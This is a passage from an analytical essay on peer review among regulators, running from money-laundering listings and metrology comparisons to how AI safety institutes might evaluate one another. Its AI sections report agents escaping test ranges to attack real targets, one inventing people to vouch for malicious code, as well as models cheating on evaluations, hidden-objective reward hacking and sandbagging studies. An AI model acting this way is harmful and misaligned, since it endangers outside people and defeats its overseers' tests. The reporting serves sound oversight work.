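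This effect is very large, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The algorithm can select only from characteristics that somebody has measured. If a bribery scandal frightens investors and also leads to a bad evaluation, the estimated effect of the list may include some of the scandal's effect. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia that followed countries over time, warns against treating a link between listing and a financial change as proof that one caused the other.

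Timing could bias an estimate in the opposite direction. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a 2026 Inter-American Development Bank working paper, points out that firms may react while the evaluation is still under way. A comparison of flows just before and just after the listing would miss any money that had already left.

Later researchers have not agreed on whether grey-listing does any economic harm. Even for blacklisting, where one would expect the largest losses, there is little sign of financial damage, though there is evidence that people widely believe in it. That belief may be enough to change policy, because a finance minister who expects investors to leave has a reason to push a new law through parliament, even if they would have stayed.

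### What a penalty does to the reviewers

The more a listing harms a country, the more reason the country has to correct its faults, but also to lobby the people who rate it. Suppose a reported fault brings a penalty of 10 and reviewers report 60% of faults, so the expected penalty for a fault is 6. If the members double the penalty to 20 and reviewers still report 60% of faults, the expected penalty rises to 12. But if reviewers become so reluctant that they report only 25%, it falls to 5, and outsiders also learn less about the country than they did under the milder penalty.

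These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how reluctant the heavier penalty makes FATF's reviewers. FATF's members list countries regularly, so they cannot be as inhibited as Europe's accreditation bodies, which suspended one member in five years. This may be partly because grey-listing is temporary and comes with a set of tasks. FATF also separates rating from listing. Assessors rate a country before the members consider listing it, although everyone involved knows that the rating can lead to a listing.

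The EU's grade in 2014 fits the same reasoning. The grade had few consequences for the EU, so the EU could more easily ignore it, and its peers may have been more willing to give it.

### Do reviewers spare their friends?

The best evidence on favouritism comes from a different kind of review, the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review. Each state's human rights record is discussed in turn, and other governments make recommendations under their own names. The state under review must say publicly which ones it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, studied more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two cycles.

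They tested four ties between the government making a recommendation and the one receiving it: similar positions in world politics, a formal military alliance, arms trade, and aid. They found strong evidence that governments comment less severely, on average, on the records of their strategic partners. North Korea takes part as well, and whether it praises or criticises a country depends mainly on how close the two are politically.

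A review that relies on friendly states for criticism will therefore get too little of it. But Terman and Voeten found that when friends did criticise, states accepted their recommendations more often than equivalent ones from states with weaker ties. A government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, but it is harder to dismiss criticism from an ally that had reason to stay quiet. In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by CISAC, a Stanford research centre, Terman argued that shaming by outsiders often makes a state's behaviour worse.

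A government that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it, and it may find a friend's recommendation easy to accept if it expects the friend not to ask about it later. The finding shows whose recommendations governments accept, but not which ones improve people's lives.

These reviewers are governments, not regulators. Their delegates speak in public about each other's most sensitive political failings, on instructions from foreign ministries that have alliances and arms contracts to protect. A bank supervisor on a Basel team has a narrower job. The secretariat chose her, she compares texts alongside colleagues from several countries, and no recommendation carries her country's name. She has fewer ways to favor an ally, so Terman and Voeten's finding probably applies to her only weakly.

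It applies more strongly to FATF's plenary, where government delegations decide other governments' ratings. But the assessors have already written down their evidence, so a delegation that wants to raise a friendly government's rating has to argue against that evidence in front of the other members. In the human rights review, a friendly government need only make a milder recommendation or change the subject.

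There is much less evidence of such favouritism in the money-laundering ratings. One reason is that researchers can see which government made each human rights recommendation, but an evaluation report gives one set of ratings for the whole team, and a plenary adopts it collectively. To detect leniency, researchers would have to compare the ratings the assessors proposed with those the plenary adopted, and check whether a country's allies had argued for the changes.

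Critics have found other distortions. In *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, Federici examined the reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and argued that the evaluators treated domestic conditions as mere background, even though they help explain why the defences work badly. In Federici's view, this leads to unrealistic expectations of what the defences can achieve. If that is right, even a team with no friends of the country on it could make the same mistake, because the fault is in the method all the teams use.

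## National measurement institutes that compare results on the same object

Reviews of national measurement institutes depend less on judgement than reviews among bank supervisors, who must decide whether a gap between two legal texts matters. Each institute keeps its country's most accurate standards of mass, length and other quantities, and calibrates instruments for laboratories that need less accuracy. The car-seat laboratory, for example, measures the force on a dummy's chest with a sensor whose accuracy depends, through a series of calibrations, on a national institute. Usually nobody else in the country can measure well enough to check that institute, so institutes in different countries measure the same things and compare their results.

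### The 1999 arrangement

The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) supervises world measurement for the states that belong to the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty. In 1999 it drew up a mutual recognition arrangement (MRA), and institutes from 38 member states and two international organisations signed it that year. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, coordinates the work. By January 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

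Under CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an institute declares what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. It might claim to calibrate 1 kg weights to within 30 micrograms, a margin normally stated at 95% confidence. Other institutes in its region review the claim and may send experts to visit. A joint committee of the regions then analyses the claim, and BIPM publishes it in a database that anyone can read. The other signatories recognise the institute's certificates for the measurements listed there.

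So far this resembles how accreditation bodies evaluate one another. An institute may ask an accreditation body to assess its quality system, and accreditation bodies depend on the accuracy of the institutes' standards. But measurement institutes must also take part in key comparisons, which test their claims by having them measure the same object or sample.

### Measuring without seeing the other answers

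A committee of specialists chooses comparisons that test the main techniques in its field. One institute, the pilot, writes a protocol that includes the method for calculating the reference value. The pilot may send a single object from one institute to the next or give each institute its own sample. The participants report a value and a detailed estimate of its uncertainty, normally within six weeks of finishing their measurements.

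If a result looks wrong, the pilot institute asks the institute that submitted it to check for numerical errors, without revealing the size or direction of the discrepancy, so the institute cannot adjust its answer to match the others. Under BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the result stands if the institute finds no numerical error. An institute can withdraw a result only if the cause lies outside its own performance, such as a fault in the object. All participants must agree on the first draft of the report, which is confidential, but the final report is public and names them.

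### The arithmetic of a comparison

Suppose that each institute reports a value *x* with a standard uncertainty *u*, which is roughly the typical size of its error. A common choice of reference value, *R*, is a weighted mean that gives more influence to institutes claiming greater precision:

*R* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …), where each weight *w* = 1/*u*².

The standard uncertainty of the reference value is *u*ᵣ = 1/√(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

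An institute's degree of equivalence consists of two numbers, its difference from the reference value and the expanded uncertainty of that difference:

*d* = *x* − *R* and *U* = 2√(*u*² − *u*ᵣ²).

The factor of 2 gives a confidence level of about 95%. The minus sign appears because the institute's result was used to calculate *R*, so their errors tend to be in the same direction. For an institute whose result was not used, the sign is plus.

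The normalised error is *E* = *d*/*U*. By convention, a result passes if *E* lies between −1 and 1.

In an invented example, four institutes weigh the same 1 kg weight, each with a standard uncertainty of 5 µg. The formula therefore counts their results equally, and *R* is the ordinary average, 17 µg above 1 kg. The standard uncertainty of *R* is 2.5 µg, so *U* = 2√(25 − 6.25) = 8.7 µg.

| Institute | Result (µg above 1 kg) | Difference *d* (µg) | Expanded uncertainty *U* (µg) | Normalised error *E* |
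|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −6 | 8.7 | −0.69 |
| B | 13 | −4 | 8.7 | −0.46 |
| C | 12 | −5 | 8.7 | −0.58 |
| D | 32 | +15 | 8.7 | 1.73 |

Institute D fails, even though its own result raised the reference value from 12 µg to 17 µg, closer to that result. If the pilot leaves D out of the average, D's difference grows to 20 µg and its expanded uncertainty to 2√(25 + 8.33) = 11.5 µg, so *E* is still 1.73. With this kind of weighted mean the two scores are always equal, so an institute cannot improve its own score by helping to set the reference value.

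But it can distort the scores of others. If D had claimed a standard uncertainty of 2.5 µg, its result would have counted four times as much as each of the others and raised the reference value to 23.4 µg. All four institutes would then have failed, D by the widest margin. The participants and the specialist committee must therefore confirm the method of calculation.

If D had claimed a standard uncertainty of 10 µg, it would have passed with a score of 0.96. The arrangement gives an institute with a persistent, significant deviation a similar option. It must either increase the uncertainty it claims or withdraw the service from the database. Its regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan to correct the problem. If the plan has not worked within six months after the problem was detected, the organisation must ask for the institute's existing claims to be greyed out in the database.

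An institute that exaggerates its precision risks publicly failing a comparison, while one that understates it may lose customers who need better measurements. Peer institutes still judge whether a correction is good enough, but the comparison reveals discrepancies without anyone having to accuse a colleague.

### Ten institutes weigh a kilogram

Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, so in principle any institute with the right experiment can produce its own kilogram. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports how the kilograms of ten institutes compared. Six institutes, including BIPM, used a Kibble balance, which balances an object's weight against an electromagnetic force. China's institute used a related device, the joule balance. The institutes of Germany, Japan and Taiwan used spheres of highly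 purified silicon and worked out their mass, in effect, by counting the atoms.

Each institute measured one or two 1 kg weights and sent them to BIPM, which compared them with one another in March and April 2025. Each score in the last column is the difference from the reference value divided by the expanded uncertainty of that difference.

| Institute | Difference from reference value (µg) | Expanded uncertainty (µg) | Normalised error |
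|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +20.2 | 19.8 | 1.02 |
| Taiwan | +14.7 | 75.3 | 0.20 |
| France | +9.9 | 72.4 | 0.14 |
| United States | −4.3 | 23.6 | −0.18 |
| BIPM | −7.0 | 71.1 | −0.10 |
| Germany | −7.8 | 24.1 | −0.32 |
| Japan | −10.7 | 40.1 | −0.27 |
| China | −21.5 | 57.2 | −0.38 |
| Türkiye | −25.2 | 72.3 | −0.35 |
| Switzerland | −40.4 | 107.5 | −0.38 |

Switzerland's result was furthest from the reference value but passed easily because Switzerland had claimed the least precision. Canada's result was just over the 95% limit, which is weak evidence of a fault, since there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one of ten sound institutes will exceed that limit. Stock and colleagues tested the results as a set and found them consistent.

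The clear outlier was a second weight from China, which is not in the table. Its result differed from that of China's first weight by 195 µg, and I estimate its normalised error at about 2.4.

BIPM asked the Chinese institute to check its figures, but the institute found nothing wrong. Its weighings before and after the trip to France differed by only 15 µg. The weight may have changed earlier, just after the institute measured it in the joule balance, but nobody could confirm this. BIPM and the institute agreed to leave the weight out of the calculation. That was somewhat generous, since the rules require a clear fault in the object to exclude it. The published tables still include the excluded result, so any reader can see the discrepancy and question the decision.

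The figures in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) give Germany a normalised error of about −1.0 in the 2019 comparison and −1.3 in the next one, in 2021. Germany's institute, PTB, later found that its analysis of X-ray measurements of the silicon spheres' surfaces had underestimated the oxygen there. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of the surface layers, and PTB concluded that the fault had affected its two earlier results in a similar way. The gap between Germany and Canada, 50 µg in 2021, fell to 28 µg. The comparisons had revealed a problem before anyone knew its cause, whereas a visiting expert might well have approved the faulty analysis.

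### A reference value made from the participants' results

The group set the reference value itself, as the weighted mean of nine participants' results. Canada, the United States and Germany each had between 20% and 30% of the weight. Taiwan's result did not count because Taiwan is not a full member of the Metre Convention. According to the 1999 arrangement, a reference value is usually a "close, but not necessarily the best, approximation" to the true value.

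The kilogram that customers receive also depends on a consensus value, based on the last three comparisons, because the experiments do not yet agree well enough for each institute to rely on its own. In 2026 the average of the three reference values was 14.9 µg below the mass unit that BIPM maintains from the old metal prototype. The previous consensus value was 7 µg below BIPM's unit, and the specialists limit each change to 5 µg to keep the value stable. They set the new value at 12 µg below, rather than at the average, with an uncertainty of 20 µg, from 1 March 2026. The difference between 12 and 14.9 is well within that uncertainty.

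The institutes are therefore still evaluating one another, but their results on the same object constrain those evaluations. Institutes A, B and C may like and respect their colleagues at D, but they can't deny that D reported 32 µg when they reported about 12, even if they disagree about the cause.

Agreement is less informative, because a key comparison, like a group of human reviewers, can miss an error that all its participants share. If every result is too high by the same amount *b*, the reference value is also too high by *b*, and subtracting one from the other cancels the error. In the invented example, adding 35 µg to all four results would leave every difference, uncertainty and score unchanged.

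Participants may share part of an error. Taiwan's institute measured only the surface of its silicon sphere and took the other properties, such as the volume of the core, from PTB, Germany's institute. Its agreement with PTB is therefore poor evidence that PTB measured those properties correctly. Agreement between a silicon sphere and a Kibble balance is much better evidence, because the two methods rely on different physics.

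### Thirty-five micrograms

Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype. BIPM rarely had access to this cylinder. After comparisons in 1988–1992, BIPM maintained the unit of mass on ten working standards, as its *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg* explains, and used them to calibrate the kilograms of national institutes.

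The institutes later compared 1 kg steel weights to check that their standards were consistent, and the results agreed well (*CCM.M-K4 Final Report*, 2014). But when BIPM took out the prototype again in 2014 to prepare for the new definition of the kilogram, it found that its own working standards had lost mass. BIPM's mass unit had shifted by 35 µg over 22 years, according to CIPM (2015). That was larger than the 28 µg uncertainty that the most precise institutes then claimed for calibrating 1 kg weights.

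The shift had spread to the national institutes through BIPM's certificates. PTB's *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes* puts the correction at about −4 µg for calibrations in 2003, growing to −35 µg for those in 2013. BIPM updated the certificates it had issued in those years, and CIPM advised the institutes to consider whether their own customers needed to know. CIPM decided not to correct the published results of the comparisons. Those results correctly recorded how well the institutes agreed, but they did not show that the institutes' common source had drifted.

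An outside check existed, but BIPM had not used it for more than 20 years. BIPM has since divided its working standards into three groups. It uses the first throughout the year, checks the first against the second annually, and checks the second every five years against the third, which is otherwise left alone. Differences between the groups can now reveal changes caused by handling.

### A constant from 1961

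The second case needed a different method to expose the error. Ozone near the ground is a pollutant, and most instruments measure it by shining ultraviolet light through air and recording how much the ozone absorbs. The instruments convert this absorption into a concentration by dividing by a constant for how strongly an ozone molecule absorbs the light. For decades, national institutes used a value that a researcher named Hearn measured in 1961.

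If the value used for ozone's absorption cross-section is too large, every instrument that relies on it reports too little ozone. The ratio between two instruments' readings stays the same, because both use the same value. *How to implement the new absorption cross-section for ozone concentration measurements* (Brewer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that the institutes' reference instruments agreed very well in a continuing key comparison.

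Chemists can also measure ozone by reacting it with nitric oxide and working out how much reacted, which does not require Hearn's constant. Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies and BIPM each tried this, and both found 2–3% more ozone than the light-based instruments. An institute entering the key comparison with the chemical method alone might have looked like the outlier. If its claimed uncertainty had been small enough, it would have faced pressure under the rules to widen that uncertainty or withdraw its service, even though its result was closer to the truth than the majority's.

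A group of specialists then reviewed fourteen independent sets of measurements from 1959 to 2016 and recommended a constant about 1.2% lower. This raises ozone readings by about the same amount, which closes only about half of the gap that the chemical method had revealed. The new constant is also a consensus value, but it draws on several methods, so a single mistake is less likely to affect every result.

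Institutes and monitoring networks were to adopt the new value between January 2025 and January 2026. The key comparison switched to it on 1 January 2025, according to BIPM's *Guide to updating Calibration and Measurement Capabilities (CMCs) for ozone amount fraction* (2024). By then Hearn's measurement was more than 60 years old. Correcting a shared error can take years even after an independent method exposes it, because a network that changes its constant before its neighbours will seem to have more polluted air.

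### Proficiency tests for ordinary laboratories

Few laboratories take part in key comparisons, but many more depend on them. Global ACI promotes the acceptance of results from more than 70,000 accredited calibration and test laboratories, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. These laboratories can compare their results through proficiency tests, and accreditation bodies also accredit the organisations that run these tests.

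In a typical test, the organiser adds lead to a large batch of water, checks that the bottles are alike and sends one to each laboratory. It then often calculates a score

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *s*,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the reference value and *s* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is unsatisfactory. A laboratory that reports 12 when the reference value is 10 and the acceptable spread is 0.5 scores 4, so it has to find out what went wrong.

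The usefulness of the test depends on where *X* comes from. If the organiser knows how much lead it added, or asks a national institute to measure the water, the test provides an outside check. If the organiser uses the participants' average, an error they all share will cancel out, as it did with ozone.

Proficiency tests could also provide evidence about accreditation bodies. If laboratories accredited by one body failed much more often than similar laboratories elsewhere, that body's peers would have a reason to investigate that did not depend on an evaluator's willingness to criticise. The comparison would have to account for some laboratories taking harder tests than others.

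But a good score shows only that a laboratory can measure the sample correctly. Staff usually know which bottle is the test, so they may give it to their best chemist or measure it several times. Organisers can reduce this problem by disguising the sample as an ordinary order, though this is harder to arrange. The test also does not show whether staff collect ordinary samples properly, so a laboratory that measures lead accurately could still fill its customers' bottles from the wrong tap.

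Impartiality is even harder to test in a comparison, because no customer stands to gain from a particular result. A laboratory that scores very well might still round a borderline result in favour of its largest client. A crash laboratory might likewise measure forces accurately but let the manufacturer choose an unusually strong seat for the test.

Much of what regulators do cannot be checked against a reference value. An organiser could give ten inspectors the same file on a damaged lift and ask whether they would shut it down. The answers would show how consistent the inspectors were, but the "right" answer would come from other experts, who might share their training and assumptions. The exercise also would not show whether an inspector would shut down a real lift while its owner was threatening to sue. Comparing results on identical samples would not have exposed the weaknesses that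 the Grenfell inquiry found at UKAS.

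## What mutual evaluation could mean for AI safety institutes

Measurement institutes can compare their results by weighing the same kilogram, but AI safety institutes have no such reference object, because nobody knows exactly what an advanced AI system can do. These institutes are government bodies that test such systems, often before release, for example to find out whether a model could break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. A wrong answer can lead to weak safeguards on a dangerous model or needless restrictions on a harmless one, and few outsiders have the access to repeat the tests.

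A network of these institutes has existed since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, as Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced. The UK's member, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of that department and has published frank accounts of its own mistakes.

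### Joint tests that compare methods

The network has presented three joint testing exercises at its meetings.

| Meeting | Leading members | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | General knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages |
| Paris, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Whether safeguards work in languages other than English |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | UK, Singapore, Japan | Agents, which are AI systems that plan and act by themselves |

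In the language exercise, the institutes put harmful requests to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes had an AI system grade the answers, and human graders did not always agree with it, so part of the difference between languages could come from the grading.

The agent exercise covered cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. The Commission also reports that small changes in a test's design can alter its results significantly. In 2026, for example, AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changed how capable a model appeared and how fast the best models seemed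 to be improving. If one institute stops an agent after an hour and another lets it work all night, they may reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

Australia took part in both of the later exercises. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the main aim of the agent exercise as improving test methods, not ranking models. The exercises did not rank the institutes either. A measurement institute may have to withdraw a service after a deviant result, whereas an AI safety institute that gets one only learns something about its method.

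American and British testers came closer to a real comparison in December 2024, when both examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran independent tests of its biological, cyber and software skills, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had not compared results until both sets were final.

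AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agree. They agree, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report enough detail for others to repeat the work, give uncertainties, and check the records of what a model did for signs that something went wrong with the test. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report form should be.

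The network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping logs. Guidance on agents is to follow, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Institutes could come to use this guidance as the standard for checking one another, much as accreditation bodies work from joint rules. But AISI's accounts of the network's work don't mention any member evaluating another, and none appears to have done so.

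### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find protected data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of these, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

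AISI blamed its own choices as well as the models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had the companies' misuse filters switched off. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

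The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its security staff saw unusual traffic. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Once alerted, AISI stopped every run within an hour.

An AISI team then replayed the test in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

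Anthropic examined the same runs and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the day AISI released its own findings. Both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Newer models may have had better training, or they may be better at recognising a test. The first explanation reflects well on the company that trained them, so an outside review of the evidence is useful.

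### A head start in the hardest range

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

AISI also disclosed a setup error. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once partly inside a network, but weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version. It still thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to put both models in the top risk category of OpenAI's own scale, and that the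 models can probably do more than the test showed.

Zero Energy had more outside scrutiny than most tests. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. But reviewers who approve a design may not see a mistake made during setup. The review of Arthur Andersen had a similar weakness, because an opinion on the firm's system gave no assurance about any particular audit.

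### Who reviewed the tester?

No other institute in the network is known to have reviewed AISI's work in either case. After the July test, AISI turned to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The two were still working out the scope of an independent review when AISI published its incident report in August. For Zero Energy, AISI's partners in building the range examined it, as did another part of the British government.

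METR has also investigated AI companies, on varying terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had together hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. Critics complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and still took credit for an independent investigation.

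Anthropic granted METR broader access after Claude models got into outside systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Anthropic agreed to share records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its staff to discuss confidential matters with METR. The investigation would initially last eight weeks, and the two organizations could agree to extend it.

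METR's review helped uncover an incident before its investigators drew any conclusions. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but missed a batch of runs with internet access. Its staff found this batch while collecting material for METR, and it led them to a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

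Anthropic also revised its explanation, which shows that a tester's first account of its own accident can be too lenient when written quickly, even in good faith. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it had relied too much on what they wrote.

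### Would visiting colleagues have noticed?

Suppose a team from Canada and Japan had visited AISI in June 2026. They would have learned that its cyber tests combined open internet access with disabled filters. AISI describes both as common practice among evaluators at the time, so colleagues who did the same might well have shared its blind spot and approved.

People with other backgrounds saw the matter differently. The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any limits on their network access. Given that and the disabled filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". He wrote this after the danger had become obvious, but limiting a risky program's network access is an ordinary precaution in software security.

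Attentive peer evaluators could also have found clues. AISI said in its August report that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a visitor might have asked why the cyber tests had none. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. A visiting team might have uncovered the gap if it had asked to see the records behind that finding and asked who would notice an agent cheating outside the simulation, but probably not if it had only compared AISI's manual with the network's guidance.

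### Reviewers for ten institutes

The workload would be modest. If the network evaluated each of its ten members every four years, it would carry out two or three evaluations a year. With four evaluators on each team, it would need about ten people annually, far fewer than Europe's accreditation bodies use.

Finding qualified reviewers would be harder. If only the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in 2025 could judge such work, two of them would review the third, which would soon review them in turn. This would give them ample opportunity to collude. Other members may have gained the skills since, but large differences in staff, computing and access to models are likely to remain.

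The network could add a national cyber security agency, a security firm or an organisation such as METR to each team. For the July test, a specialist in containing dangerous software would have been at least as useful as another AI evaluator. Braithwaite's mixture of guardians would therefore serve a technical purpose as well as a political one.

AISI should not help choose its own reviewers, so the UK could not appoint them in its role as coordinator. A small committee could draw names from a register and exclude anyone whose institute AISI had recently reviewed. The network would also need a rule for France and the EU, since both are members and France belongs to the EU.

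The institutes' dependence on the same few companies would be a problem even for a well-chosen team. AISI gets models before release through voluntary cooperation, and its list of publications includes partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and work with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that resents a severe report could be slower to share its next model.

Reviewers might therefore hesitate to write that another institute had grown too close to a company whose help they also need. The German-led team that criticised the European Court of Auditors for its closeness to the European Commission had more freedom, because auditors in Germany, France and Sweden do not need the Commission's permission to do their main work. AISI's open disagreement with Anthropic in October suggests that a tester can cooperate with a company and still disagree with it publicly, but one case is weak evidence.

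The institutes also share tools. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, to the public in 2024 and demonstrated its newer Engineering Playbook to the network in Seoul. If several institutes used the same software and it scored answers wrongly, their results would all shift in the same direction and agree with one another, as the ozone laboratories' results did while the laboratories relied on the same constant. Outsiders might find such a fault in the published code, but the institutes would still benefit from running some comparisons with different software.

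### Models with planted faults

Researchers have deliberately made models with known dangers, since none occur naturally. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model trained at Anthropic to have a concealed aim, which was to get high scores from the automated system that graded its answers in training, including by exploiting that system's errors. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three of them worked it out. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal parameters or training data, did not.

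Planting faults for an institute to find provides the outside check that peer review among regulators usually lacks. Whoever plants a fault can show it to everyone after the test, so nobody has to rely on a colleague's opinion of how well the institute searched. It also takes less tact to report that a team missed a fault than to call its work careless.

Some faults are much harder to find than others. In 2025 AISI published the results of a similar game that tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained some models to underperform, and another could not reliably tell them from models that were simply weaker. How well an institute does might therefore depend on which organiser chose the faults.

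In an exercise for the network, an organiser could prepare 20 models, planting a fault in 10 and leaving the others alone. Each institute would examine all 20 without knowing how many are faulty. The clean models are necessary because an institute that called every model faulty would otherwise get full marks.

Twenty models would be too few to distinguish between institutes of similar ability. Suppose one institute finds 8 of the 10 faults and another finds 5. If both would find 65% of such faults in the long run, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. Finding none would suggest a real weakness, but a ranking of institutes would mostly reflect chance. Organisers would have to accumulate results over several years, and the models used in each round would be of little further use once the answers were released.

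The organiser must also decide what access each institute gets to the test models. If one institute can examine a model's parameters and another can only converse with it, their scores will reflect access as much as skill, so equal access would make the comparison of skill fairer. A second round, with the access each institute normally gets from companies, would show how much any limits on that access hamper its real work. Models with freely downloadable parameters would be useful because the organiser could alter one without a company's help.

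Staff will try harder when they know they are being examined. To avoid this, a company could occasionally hand over an altered model as though it were the real one, like a disguised sample in a proficiency test. But there is little time for testing before a release. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, about a week before its launch, and a decoy in those four days would have taken time from testing the model that people were about to use. Organisers could use decoys at quieter times, such as during repeat tests of older models.

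Both of AISI's errors in 2026 were in the tests, so planting faults in models would not have exposed them. An organiser could also plant faults in tests. It might give an institute a range with contradictory instructions, or one with an unintended exit that leads only to a dummy network, and see whether staff notice before they start the agents. Airlines' simulator instructors similarly simulate engine failures without warning. The exercise would still include only mistakes the organiser had thought of, so organisers from different professions should take turns.

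### When two companies tested each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a small mutual evaluation. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more willing than its own to help with harmful requests, but judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

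This was the kind of direct exchange that INTOSAI advises against and the American accountants prohibited. The two companies still published criticism of each other. As competitors, they had some reason to look for faults, like the American audit firms that were stricter with their neighbours. They also had reason to be polite, since either could criticise back or refuse to take part again. One exercise cannot show which motive would be stronger over ten years.

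The companies examined each other's models, not each other's skill as testers. National institutes could go further by running each other's tests on the same model. If Japan's institute ran a British test and got a much lower score than the British institute had, the two institutes would have to find out whether the difference came from the computing limit, the instructions or an error. They would learn more if they gave their results to a third party before discussing them.

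### Who could read a report

A review of an institute would contain some details that nobody should publish. In a 2026 contribution to the network's work, Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets or questions about biological weapons. The same approach would suit peer reviews, because reviewers could withhold the dangerous questions and still tell the public that an institute had failed to monitor its agents or had let a company rewrite its findings.

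AISI's incident report shows how much an institute can make public. It includes the number of runs, the choices that AISI regrets and the changes it plans, but omits what an attacker would need to repeat the episode. Because AISI published the report, Willison could criticise the lack of network limits. Accreditation bodies keep their evaluation reports confidential, so he could not have read one.

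Secrecy would also limit the reviewers. A government may show its most sensitive tests to some allies but not others, so a reviewer from a less trusted member would miss the work where mistakes matter most. The network could ask reviewers with security clearance to examine that work and publish a statement of what they checked. Readers would have to trust those reviewers, but they would know which areas no outsider had checked.

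### What a bad report could cost

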